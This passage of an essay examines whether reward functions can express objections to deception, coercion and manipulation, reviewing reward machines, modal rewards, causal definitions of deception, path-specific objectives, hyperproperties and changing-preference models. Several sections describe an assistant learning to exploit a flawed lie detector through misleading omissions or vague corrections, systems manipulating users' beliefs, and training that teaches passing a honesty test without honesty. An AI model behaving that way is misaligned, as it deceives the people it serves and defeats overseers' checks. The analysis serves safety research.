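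Another approach is to replace the formula with rewards that approximate it. According to *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), researchers first proposed such a translation for this kind of learning in 2014, and in 2019 others found cases where it was wrong. Later methods fixed the errors, but they have settings such as a discount factor. The best policy for the rewards is guaranteed to be best for the formula only as those settings approach a limit they never reach, so in practice the agent is again only penalized for lying.

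The theorem is a serious obstacle to proving that a system will never deceive anyone. It matters less to a designer who wants good behaviour in conversations of limited length, because both the ban and the correction rule become finitary if every conversation ends within, say, 200 steps. The theorem also covers every possible environment, including ones with extremely rare traps, so an algorithm with no guarantee may still do well in most real environments.

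### Learning the machine from people's reactions

So far, the designer has written the reward machine, but an algorithm can also infer one from examples of rewards. This would help if people can rate a conversation but can't state the rule they are applying. Most such algorithms assume that the same history always earns the same reward, but people's ratings vary. A volunteer might rate consent after a lie at −0.8 one day and −1.2 the next. An algorithm that requires exact matches would either find no machine that fits or build a huge one with a separate rule for every fluctuation.

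Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, address this with machines that output probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. They prove that two machines lead to the same optimal policy if their average rewards are equal at every step of every sequence of events, so their algorithm has to learn only the averages. In their two case studies, it performed substantially better than methods that ignore the noise.

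The method requires a known limit on how much the rewards vary, and the variation must not hide the differences that matter. Ratings of around 1 after the truth and around −1 after a lie are easy to separate if each varies by 0.2. But if ratings of one kind of conversation vary by a full point in either direction, the algorithm may fail to separate it from another kind whose ratings fall within the same range, even if their averages differ. This makes mild objections from people who rate inconsistently the hardest to learn.

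Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, try to remove the labelling function, which they object must be rewritten for each environment and extended for each new task. Their machines move between machine states based on formulas about the raw state, such as "x is less than 5". One of their algorithms learns the machine during training, from either a list of possible conditions or templates for them. In their experiments, which included a version of the office task with continuous positions, the new machines matched the results of ordinary reward machines.

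This works well for an objection that depends on measurable quantities. For example, a rule that patients must have at least 24 hours between hearing the risks and signing a form requires tracking only the time since the explanation. But the conditions are linear inequalities between numbers, and no simple inequality on the text of a message separates lies from honest statements. A designer could add a "probability that this message is a lie" to the state and set a threshold for it, but calculating that probability would again require a labelling function. Learning the machine from rewards has the same problem, because someone must already have given the dishonest conversations lower rewards.

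### Something has to label the lie

All of these methods assume that something can already label an event as a lie. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the events as ones the agent can detect. Yang and colleagues call the labelling function a classifier, and Corazza and colleagues suggest thinking of labels as knowledge the user provides. In an office with coffee and decorations, the label follows from the robot's position. It is much harder to say what makes a statement a lie, and mistakes in the label directly affect the reward.

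Suppose that all volunteers agree to take part after a lie, but only 60% do after an honest description, and that a refusal is worth 0. Honesty followed by a request then returns 0.6 on average. If the detector misses a fraction m of lies, the machine stays in "clean" after those lies and pays 1 for the consent. Lying and then asking returns

m × 1 + (1 − m) × (−1) = 2m − 1

This is more than 0.6 only if m is above 0.8. So it seems that even a poor detector would make honesty the better policy.

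That conclusion holds only if the assistant's lies are a random sample of all lies, but training does not select them at random. Suppose the detector catches 95% of lies overall but never catches a misleading omission. An assistant that learns to mislead people by leaving things out gets a return of 1, which is more than an honest assistant gets. It also satisfies both LTL formulas, because the label "lie" never appears.

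The label "correct" has similar problems. If a vague remark that "some details may vary" counts as a correction, the assistant can lie, add the remark and collect the full reward for consent. The detector can also mistake a true statement for a lie. The machine then moves to "lied, not corrected", and the assistant has to retract something true before it can earn any reward by asking.

Researchers have begun to work on unreliable labels, for example in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024). Random errors are easier to allow for than errors that an agent has a reason to find and exploit. A more elaborate machine or formula can't correct such errors, because it receives only the labels, not the conversation.

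## Can a record of events show that someone was deceived or coerced?

Even a complete and accurate record of what people said and did may not show whether someone was deceived or coerced. Coercion depends on what would have happened if the person had refused, and lying depends on what the speaker believed. Two cases can therefore produce identical records even though someone did wrong in only one of them. A reward that depends only on recorded events has to treat those cases alike, however much memory it has.

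### Consent under an unspoken threat

Suppose an assistant recruits a company's employees for a medical study, and one of them agrees to take part. The record of events would contain the assistant's request and her agreement. It would be the same whether employees could refuse without consequences or her manager would have cut her hours for refusing.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites a definition of coercion that fits this example, in which someone's acceptable choices are limited to one. The paper points out that coercion leaves a person's ability to make decisions intact. The employee at the threatening company reasons well and picks the only acceptable option, so her behaviour doesn't reveal the threat.

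Often a threat can influence her only if she has heard about it, and a long enough record would contain the moment when she did. But she may know nothing about the manager's habits and agree because the study interests her. Like the voter whose ballot has one name on it, she then has no real alternative, although everything she sees and hears is the same as at the fair company. Employees at both companies may also have heard the same rumour about cut hours, which is true at only one of them.

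### Rewards that depend on what could have happened

Skalse and Abate distinguish categorical facts, which concern what is true ("nothing travels faster than light"), from modal facts, which concern what could or must be true ("nothing can travel faster than light"). Ordinary rewards and formulas in linear temporal logic both depend on categorical facts.

To express modal preferences, Skalse and Abate define a modal reward

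R◇(s, a, τ)

where τ is the environment's transition function. It covers every state, including ones that nobody ever reaches, so it contains the consequences of refusing even if nobody refuses.

Suppose the assistant can either ask the employee or leave her alone, and she always agrees if it asks. A modal reward can be 1 for asking when she could refuse without consequences, −1 for asking when she would lose hours for refusing, and 0 for leaving her alone.

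| | Ask | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Modal reward at the fair company | 1 | 0 |
| Modal reward at the threatening company | −1 | 0 |
| Return from an ordinary reward at either company | x | y |

Under an ordinary reward, asking has the same return, x, at both companies, because the same states and actions occur. If x is greater than y, the return for leaving employees alone, then asking has the higher return even under a threat. If y is greater, leaving employees alone has the higher return even at the fair company.

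Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 3) that for any modal reward and any single transition function, some ordinary reward ranks all policies the same way the modal reward does. But no single ordinary reward does this for every transition function, unless the modal reward is "vacuous".

The claim about a single environment is easy to prove. A designer who knows τ can insert it into the modal reward and use R(s, a) = R◇(s, a, τ), which in the example gives 1 for asking at the fair company and −1 for asking at the other. The claim about all environments is true by definition, because Skalse and Abate call a modal reward vacuous if one ordinary reward matches its ranking under every transition function. (A vacuous reward can still vary with τ. For instance, its values might double in some environments without changing any ranking.) The theorem is informative only because some modal rewards are not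 vacuous, as the example of the two companies shows.

Skalse and Abate don't think it is enough for an ordinary reward to match a modal reward in one known environment. For example, to turn the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state" into an ordinary reward, a designer would have to list every state from which the start is reachable. This is laborious and requires a detailed model of the environment, whereas the point of reinforcement learning is to specify tasks for environments that nobody has modelled.

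Choosing an ordinary reward often requires some knowledge of the environment too. The right penalty for drugging, for example, depended on how much permanent contentment was worth. But a very large penalty would have worked in many environments, while no ordinary reward works at both companies.

An ordinary reward does better if some people refuse. Suppose a share q of employees refuse whatever the consequences, each consent is worth 1, and the designer subtracts w whenever someone loses hours. At the threatening company, asking then has an average return of

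(1 − q) − qw

This is below 0 only if w > (1 − q)/q. The penalty w has to exceed 9 if one employee in ten refuses, and 999 if one in a thousand does. The penalty therefore has to grow as the threat becomes more effective, and no penalty is large enough if the threat stops everyone from refusing.

Even a modal reward can't capture a threat that the assistant itself would carry out, because a modal reward depends on how the environment responds and not on what the assistant would do. For example, two assistants might ask equally politely, but one would report anyone who refused. If everyone agrees, their policies differ only in a state that neither assistant reaches, so neither an ordinary reward nor a modal one can separate them.

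Skalse and Abate also sketch how an agent could learn modal tasks without knowing τ in advance. While learning its main task, the agent estimates how well it could do at certain other tasks, such as getting back to the start, and its reward depends on these estimates. They leave testing to future work. Applying the method to coercion would be difficult, because the relevant task ("refuse and keep your hours") belongs to the employee, not the agent. The agent would also need data on what happens to people who refuse, and if the threat works, nobody refuses, so there are no such data.

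### Lies and honest mistakes

In the earlier example, a local who was either mistaken or lying gave a tourist wrong directions. Suppose he told her to turn left to reach a station that is on the right.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, use a definition that separates the two, which comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy* by Ward and three co-authors. It applies to structural causal games, which are diagrams of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are matters of chance, and the others are the players' decisions and payoffs. In such a game, a speaker S deceives a target T about a statement φ if three conditions hold:

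1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

The definition lets us infer belief and intention from behaviour. Someone believes φ if they act as though they had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if they had observed that it is false. The mistaken local believes that the station is on the left, because he would have sent the tourist to the right if he had seen it on that side. The liar wants tourists to get lost, so he would have sent her to the right if he had seen the station on the left. He therefore does not believe that it is on the left.

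Roughly, S intends an outcome if that outcome is S's reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether S would be content to switch policies if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows its own strength and decides whether to defend its position or retreat. A target sees this decision but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The table shows the signaller's average payoff.

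| Signaller's policy | The target attacks if the signaller retreats | The target never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 2.8 | 3 |

The signaller does best by always defending, but only because this prevents attacks. If it were certain that the target would never attack, it would switch to the honest policy, so by the test it intends to prevent the attack. When the signaller is weak, the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller doesn't count as believing that it is strong, because it would defend whatever it observed about its strength. All three conditions hold, so a weak signaller that defends is deceiving the target.

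Suppose that a weak signaller gets its extra point for defending instead, perhaps because it is proud. It would then defend even if the target never attacked, so it doesn't intend to prevent an attack and is not deceiving anyone. Both games produce the same record of events, in which a weak signaller defended and the target did not attack.

The definition may be too broad. Suppose a car dealer offers a discount to persuade a customer to buy a car. The customer has assumed on her own that the engine is new, and the dealer knows it is not. This case meets all three conditions: the dealer intentionally causes the purchase, the customer's false belief affects her decision, and the dealer does not share that belief. Some people would call this deception, but others would say that the dealer merely took advantage of a mistake, having done nothing to create the false belief.

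A tester can apply the definition to software without examining its internal workings. Nobody can send the local back to the same street corner with different knowledge, but a tester can rerun a program with different inputs. Sahbane and colleagues wrote an algorithm that does this for every possible setting of a game. It never misclassifies a policy under their definition, but it would probably be too slow for anything much larger than their two one-step games.

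### Four elements of manipulation

A system can mislead people without saying anything false. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep you off a plane tells you about real, recent plane crashes. Because manipulation doesn't have to involve false beliefs, Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of it. They describe four elements that a definition of manipulation might include.

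| Element | Question | What an observer needs besides the record |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Did influencing the person increase the system's reward in training? | Details of the training and of what affects the reward |
| Intent | Did the system choose its behaviour because of that influence? | Its behaviour in other circumstances, or access to its internal workings |
| Covertness | Was the person unaware of the attempt to influence them? | What the person understood |
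| Harm | Would the person have been better off otherwise? | What would have happened otherwise |

Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which is covert, from persuasion, where people know of an attempt to influence them and accept it, and coercion, where they know of it but don't accept it. Covertness is hard to measure, partly because people may not understand the system and partly because asking whether it influenced them can prompt them to say yes.

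Judging whether someone was harmed requires a comparison, and people disagree about which one to use. For example, researchers could compare a person's beliefs after a conversation with their beliefs before it, but then a news service that keeps people well informed would seem to harm them. Researchers could instead compare the person's beliefs with what they would have believed without the service, but it isn't clear what they would have read in its place.

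There is no agreed way to measure intent. Leaving it out would also cause problems, because a system that tries random actions during training may manipulate someone by accident. An incentive is easier to establish, since developers control the training, but it doesn't prove manipulation, because a system may never learn to exploit it. An untrained system could also, in principle, manipulate people by chance. Carroll and colleagues still expect incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, which makes removing those incentives worthwhile.

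### Ignoring reward from a forbidden route

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to remove such incentives. It calls part of the world "delicate" if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate interference with it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. A designer can stop rewarding the system for any effect it achieves by changing those beliefs, instead of trying to reward the right ones.

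Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 1 whenever a patient consents to a treatment. It can affect the reward by two routes:

action → patient's beliefs → consent → reward

action → convenience → consent → reward

A path-specific objective removes the arrow from the action to the patient's beliefs. To evaluate an action, the training process calculates the reward as if the patient had the beliefs that a default action would have produced. With Z for the delicate part of the world and ā for the default action, the value of action a is

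U(a, Z under ā)

Here the default is to hand over a standard leaflet.

| Action | Actual chance of consent | Chance used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the standard leaflet | 40% | 40% |
| Give false reassurance | 90% | 40% |
| Clear up a real misunderstanding | 60% | 40% |
| Offer a home visit | 50% | 50% |

An ordinary reward favours false reassurance. Under the path-specific objective, false reassurance earns no more than the leaflet, and the assistant offers a home visit. The designer doesn't have to list every misleading remark or detect one when it occurs. However, the assistant also gains nothing by clearing up a misunderstanding. Sahbane and colleagues found the same problem in a game where a speaker could earn points only by influencing a listener's bet. The speaker learned nothing under a path-specific objective. It reached the best honest policy when they rejected any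 new policy that their deception test flagged, but this method needs a safe policy to start from.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate their method, the path-specific objective, with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1, and the short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the short way and the agent can push them into a river. A standard agent pushes the person and collects 10. With the path-specific objective, the training process evaluates the short way as if the person were still there, so that route earns nothing and the agent goes the long way round.

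However, if the person ends up in the river for another reason, the agent takes the short way. It does so even if it pushed them in by accident, which happens occasionally if the agent sometimes acts at random. Farquhar and colleagues consider this adaptability desirable in many cases. It seems less desirable for deception, because a patient whom the assistant misled by accident would probably object if it then used their mistaken belief to obtain consent.

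The method requires a lot of knowledge. The designer needs a causal diagram, which means deciding, for example, where beliefs end and preferences begin. They also have to choose a default action and estimate what the delicate part of the world would have been like under it. To make the estimate, they can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how beliefs normally change, or assume that beliefs stay the same. Except for effects one step ahead, experiments alone can't determine the quantity the method uses, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Someone also has to observe beliefs at least partly and decide which parts of the world are delicate, which is a moral question.

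Even then, the method removes only the incentive to mislead people, and a system may still mislead them as a side effect. In a simulated recommendation service, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but preferences drifted somewhat even when the recommendations were random. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part of the world to be stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be harmful. They acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

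### Comparing several possible runs

Computer security researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. They want to guarantee that secret information has no effect on what the public can see, and no single run of a program can establish this. Clarkson and Schneider explain why in *Hyperproperties* (2009). Some rules, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", apply to one run at a time, and a system obeys such a rule if every one of its runs does. Other rules, which they call hyperproperties, apply to the whole set of runs that a system can produce.

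The rule "the user's choice did not depend on the speaker's hidden aim" is about whole systems. For example, an adviser might recommend insurance plan A or B to customers who have identical needs and always follow the advice. The adviser sometimes gets a secret commission for selling plan A.

| Adviser | Plan sold with a commission | Plan sold without one | Does the choice depend on the commission? |
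|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | No |
| Always B | B | B | No |
| Follows the money | A | B | Yes |
| Avoids the money | B | A | Yes |

No rule about single runs can permit the first two advisers and forbid the others. A rule that permits the first two must permit selling A both with a commission and without one, since "always A" does both, and it must permit selling B in both cases too. "Follows the money" only sells A with a commission and B without one, so the rule must permit that adviser as well.

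Giving scores to complete records doesn't solve the problem either, even if the record includes the secret commission. Let p be the chance of a commission and f the score for each record. An adviser who sells x with a commission and y without one has the expected score

p f(commission, x) + (1 − p) f(no commission, y)

The totals for the two pairs are equal, as they were for the pupils who wanted consistent marking, so no scoring rule can rank both independent advisers above both of the others. Adding memory to the state solved the pupils' problem, but it doesn't help here. Each customer meets the adviser only once, so nobody can record what the adviser would have done without the commission.

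A designer who knows that A is the better plan can reward selling A. But people usually consult an adviser because they don't know which plan is better, and that is when a rule about independence is most useful.

Another difference is that removing some of a system's possible runs can break a hyperproperty but never a rule about single runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit, so its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. A restricted version that always outputs the secret does nothing the original couldn't do, yet it reveals it. Training often narrows a system's behaviour, so a system that passes a test of independence may fail it after further training.

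*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, a survey by Finkbeiner (2025), describes HyperLTL, which extends linear temporal logic with statements about several runs. The adviser's independence takes the form

∀r ∀r′: (need in r ↔ need in r′) → G (choice in r ↔ choice in r′)

In words, if customers have the same needs in two possible runs, those runs also contain the same choices, so the commission can't affect the choices. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), which introduced HyperLTL, also proposed a more expressive logic that can describe what someone knows. Usually, a person counts as knowing something if it is true in every possible run that looks the same to them as the actual one.

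Real customers with identical needs don't all choose the same plan, so even an honest adviser would violate the formula. A more realistic requirement is that the commission doesn't noticeably change how likely customers are to choose each plan. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) extends hyperproperties to averages and other quantities for cases where yes-or-no statements are inadequate. In a Markov decision process, no algorithm can check every statement that compares the probabilities of several runs. But *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) identifies a useful group of statements that algorithms can check, often quickly. One is that a system reaches the same result with approximately equal probability from two starting states. The starting states could differ only in whether the adviser gets a commission, and the result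 could be the sale of plan A. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, 62% and 60% would pass, and 80% and 60% would fail.

This kind of check requires a model of the environment, including the customers. Without one, a tester has to estimate the probabilities from experiments. If the true probability is 60% in both cases and the tester observes 100 customers in each, chance alone produces a gap of 7 points or more between the observed rates about three times in ten. The tester therefore needs many conversations to detect small effects of a hidden aim.

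### Training on comparisons between runs

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) applies hyperproperties to reinforcement learning. It trains agents to maximize the probability of satisfying a HyperLTL formula when the transition probabilities are unknown. In one example, a firefighter robot puts out fires and a medic robot rescues victims. For every path the firefighter might take, there must be a suitable path for the medic. The method turns this requirement into a search for a policy that chooses the medic's path in response to the firefighter's.

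It then replaces "true" and "false" with a number that measures the margin by which the robots satisfy the formula. If they must always stay less than 3 squares apart, for instance, each step scores 3 minus their distance, and the lowest of these is the overall score. Distances of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1. Standard algorithms can use these scores as rewards. *HyPOLE* (Rafieioskouei, Hsu et al., 2026) extends the approach to agents that each see only part of their surroundings, and reports better results on StarCraft and wildfire tasks than the same training algorithms achieve without it.

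These experiments concern coordination between agents, but a designer could adapt the idea to deception. The designer could run the same adviser many times with and without a commission, compare how often it sells plan A, and lower its reward if the gap is too large. The reward would then depend on a comparison between runs, so it could not be calculated from a single record.

An adviser trained in this way might still give bad advice, because always recommending A passes the test even if A is the worse plan for everyone. The designer must also be able to switch the hidden aim on and off. This is easy for a commission in the system's instructions, but much harder for an aim the system acquired in training, since there may be no otherwise identical system without that aim to compare it with.

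### Adding beliefs and intentions to the state

One reply is that the state includes too few facts. The local's belief about the station is in his brain when he speaks, and the manager's readiness to cut hours is also a fact about the world. If the state included these facts, an ordinary reward could penalize saying something the speaker believes is false, or asking for consent under a threat. For the two companies, it would be enough to add whether refusal would be punished.

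In principle, a designer could add people's intentions to the state, just as they could add a record of lies, so rewards can capture some objections to coercion and deception. But an assistant's own intentions depend on the policy that training is changing. The designer could add the result of a test of that policy to the state, but what happens in the environment would then depend on the policy, which the standard model doesn't allow.

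The greater difficulty is measuring beliefs. A sensor can record what the local says, but someone has to infer what he believes, and a reward based on a wrong inference is no better than one based on a mislabelled event. With people, researchers can at least ask them what they believe. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites experiments in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday conversations about advice, and it proposes measuring manipulation by such changes.

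Honest explanations and deception can both change a user's beliefs, so a change in belief doesn't by itself show that the user was deceived. Comparing runs with and without a hidden incentive helps by estimating the incentive's effect. Suppose users' confidence in a product rises by 12 points after they talk to an agent with a hidden incentive to sell it, and by 9 points after they talk to an otherwise identical agent without the incentive. The incentive then accounts for about 3 points of the increase. This comparison measures only the effect on users, not whether the agent believed what it told them.

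An AI system's beliefs and intentions may be easier to study than a person's in some ways, because testers can rerun the system and inspect its internal workings. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model's picture of the world is usually implicit and may not use the concepts that people do. Testers might therefore fail to recognize a plan to influence someone. Training against a test can also teach the system to pass it without being honest.

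Many records together can provide evidence that a single record can't. Suppose an adviser makes ten mistakes about which plan is cheaper, and all ten favour the plan that pays a commission. If honest mistakes were equally likely to favour either plan, all ten would favour that one only about once in a thousand times. The ten records together are strong evidence that the mistakes were not innocent, even though each looks like an honest error. But if every employee of the threatening company agreed, the company's records would provide no such evidence, however many employees the assistant had asked.

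## Whose judgement counts when the process changes the person who judges?

Even if a designer could record everything that happened, including what everyone believed and intended, a recruit who gave up his old friends for a sect would still be a difficult case, because he is glad now but would once have been appalled. The reward assigned to what the sect did has to reflect his earlier judgement, his present one, or some combination of the two. A secret drug raises the same problem if it also makes the person approve of having been drugged.

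An ordinary reward function is fixed, so it can't represent a person whose standards change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) introduces a model that can represent such changes.

### A model with more than one judge

The Dynamic Reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) adds a cognitive state, θ, to the usual model. It covers anything in a person's mind that affects how they rate the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s'). The transition function

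T(s', θ' | s, θ, a)

gives the probability of the next state of the world together with the next cognitive state, so an action can change both. The system acts for H steps, called the horizon, and the rewards add up without discounting.

In the main example, a system decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or keeps him one if he already is. Doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The two outlooks rate the system's actions as follows.

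| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Altered Bob | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and the altered Bob wants to see them even if he stops believing them. The totals over ten steps therefore depend on which Bob judges them.

| Policy | Original Bob judges | Altered Bob judges | Bob judges each step as he is at the time |
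|---|---|---|---|
| Never show | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

The last column shows the real-time reward. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob still has his original outlook, and the other nine score 100 each. Over H steps, always showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100(H − 1), and never showing them earns 10H. Always showing them therefore earns less over two steps (0 against 20) but more over three (100 against 30). For any horizon longer than two steps, maximizing real-time reward means turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he strongly objects at the start.

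Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because opposite policies are optimal under his two outlooks.

People also change their minds without a machine's involvement, so "influence" needs a definition. The model includes an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states the person goes through under this policy. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person. This definition also covers side effects, which the path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues allowed.

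### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose ratings they use.

| Objective | Who rates each step | Best policy for Bob over ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at that step | Always show |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Always show |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Never show, or always show if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist |
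| Natural shifts | The person as they would probably have been at that step under inaction | Never show |
| Constrained real-time | The person as they are at that step, but only policies without influence are allowed | Never show |
| Myopic | The person as they are now, looking one step ahead | Keep Bob's current outlook |
| Privileged | One cognitive state that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice |
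| ParetoUD | Every reachable cognitive state, each of which must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Never show |

Final reward gives a system even more freedom to manipulate than real-time reward does. It favours showing Bob a conspiracy theory even if there is only one step, because Bob gives his verdict after the system has changed him, and his original objection is never counted.

Initial reward protects the original Bob, but it can also lock people into views they would have outgrown. If a therapy chatbot learns what a patient wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will keep encouraging them. Initial reward can even lead a system to change people so that they no longer hold the views it uses to evaluate outcomes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants to be a poet whether or not it would make him happy, but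 he will hate it once he is one. Under initial reward, the system persuades him to become a poet and keeps him one, even though he would then rate each step at −10.

Natural shifts reward avoids some of this lock-in by using the preferences the person would have developed without the system. It doesn't help Derek, who would keep his ambition if left alone and so still counts as wanting to be a poet. Privileged reward has the same result if the designer decides that the ambitious Derek is the real one.

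Constrained real-time reward prevents all influence, so inaction is the only optimal policy in most of the examples. It would also rule out any tutor or therapist whose purpose is to change people in ways they wouldn't have changed alone. Myopic reward makes a system much less capable and still permits influence that increases reward immediately.

ParetoUD combines two conditions. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

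EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by θ. Among the policies that pass, a Pareto-efficient one is such that no other is better for some θ and at least as good for the rest. This can allow influence. Taylor, for example, is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but all three consider staying stuck the worst result, so the system may encourage either career.

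The condition generalizes a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who argued that a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it both before and after. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had required only approval afterwards, which a manipulator can produce. However, ParetoUD gives every reachable self a veto, including selves that only manipulation could create, so in Bob's case only inaction passes.

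Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. They also decided for themselves which policies count as undesirable, and acknowledge that readers may disagree. An objective that fails in Derek's case might still be reasonable for a system that recommends recipes.

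### Can one self's happiness outweigh another's objection?

A natural defence of real-time reward is that if the altered Bob really gets 100 from each conspiracy theory, perhaps he is better off and the original Bob is being stubborn. This defence assumes that a reward of 100 means the same thing to both of them.

Carroll and colleagues test the assumption with a case in which both selves prefer inaction to influence at every step. The original self assigns a reward of 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, and the altered self assigns 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction earns 5 × 10 = 50. Influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Maximising real-time reward therefore favours influence, even though both selves prefer inaction.

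The numbers in the model represent what a reward-learning method would infer from Bob's feedback in each cognitive state. They don't measure happiness, and nothing guarantees that their scales match, so they give little support to a utilitarian argument that the change is acceptable because the altered Bob is happier. Bob could also exaggerate his ratings if he knew how the system used them. The original Bob could rate conspiracy theories at −10,000 to protect himself, the altered Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

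ParetoUD avoids the problem because it compares each self's ratings only with that same self's ratings of inaction. This is its main advantage over the other objectives, and the reason it so often recommends doing nothing.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Bob is safe under real-time reward when the horizon is 1 or 2, but short horizons may not always be best, because changing the horizon can affect influence in three ways.

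First, some kinds of influence take time, and a system that plans three steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes ten. Second, influence often lowers reward at first, and only a system with a longer horizon takes the later gains into account, as in Bob's case. Third, some influence does harm that appears later. Clickbait gets a click today but makes users trust the service less, so a system that plans one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

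These effects can combine. In one example, leaving a person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Influence is optimal only if the horizon is 6 to 15 steps long.

Theorem 1 describes when a long horizon makes influence optimal under real-time reward. It covers finite, deterministic environments in which the person has two possible cognitive states and can't return from the second to the first. If the best long-run average reward after influence, as judged by the altered self, is higher than the best without influence, as judged by the original self, then all optimal policies influence the person once the horizon is long enough. This is because changing the person loses a fixed amount of reward, while the gain grows with every further step.

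The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is similar. Compared with doing nothing, showing him conspiracy theories loses 110 in reward at the first step and gains 90 at each later one. Even if he rated the first one at −10,000 instead of −100, influence would become optimal at 113 steps. Under real-time reward, a stronger objection only increases the number of steps needed for manipulation to become optimal.

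It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A video service might choose videos one at a time, using predictions of how long the whole viewing session will last. Carroll and colleagues argue that if the service keeps retraining on its own results and predicts accurately enough, its choices approach those of a system that plans over the whole session.

### Does it help to add θ to the state?

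State augmentation solved several earlier problems by recording in the state what a person objects to. A designer could do the same here and use a single reward, R(s, θ, a, s', θ').

Carroll and colleagues reply that this leaves the original question open. Recording that Bob is now a conspiracy theorist doesn't settle whether his approval counts. If the reward at each step must use the θ of that step, the result is real-time reward, with all its faults. If it can use a different θ, the designer still needs a rule for choosing which one to use.

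Conversely, they prove that once the designer has chosen a rule, an ordinary reward can implement it. The proof uses the earlier construction for turning any score into a reward, with the cognitive states included in the history.

They also argue that the mathematics alone can't identify the right judge. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energizes her, or leave her alone. When tired, Diana rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energized, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. Bob's case has the same ratings and transitions. Many people would nonetheless let the trainer nudge Diana but stop the other system from converting Bob, and no rule based only on the formal structure can do both.

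### A limit of rewards or a question in ethics?

The comparison between Bob and Diana works because the model leaves out most of what people would use to tell them apart. Conspiracy theories give Bob false beliefs, whereas a nudge to exercise need not mislead Diana about anything. A human adviser who saw only the two tables of numbers couldn't tell the two cases apart either. Carroll and colleagues accept that one could call the model incomplete, but reply that including every relevant fact is very hard in practice. They are right, but every formal description of the case has this difficulty, whether or not it includes a reward.

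*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, considers how someone came to express or change their values when judging whether a model distorted them. It doesn't count it as distortion if the model helps someone articulate values they already held, or corrects a factual mistake and their values change as a result.

The question of which self should judge is also older than reinforcement learning. Doctors and families face it when a patient with severely impaired mental abilities wants things their former self would have rejected. On one view, the patient's present perspective has authority as long as the patient can still value things, and former values matter only after that. *Remaining True to Ourselves* rejects the idea that either perspective must have exclusive authority. This dispute doesn't involve reward functions, so a better one wouldn't resolve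 it.

The main difficulty is an ethical question that any formalism faces. But the DR-MDP also has a gap of its own, because it can express a preference about influence only indirectly, through ratings of actions. A designer could fill this gap by letting people rate the change from one reward function to another, as Carroll and colleagues suggest. Bob could then object to the conversion itself.

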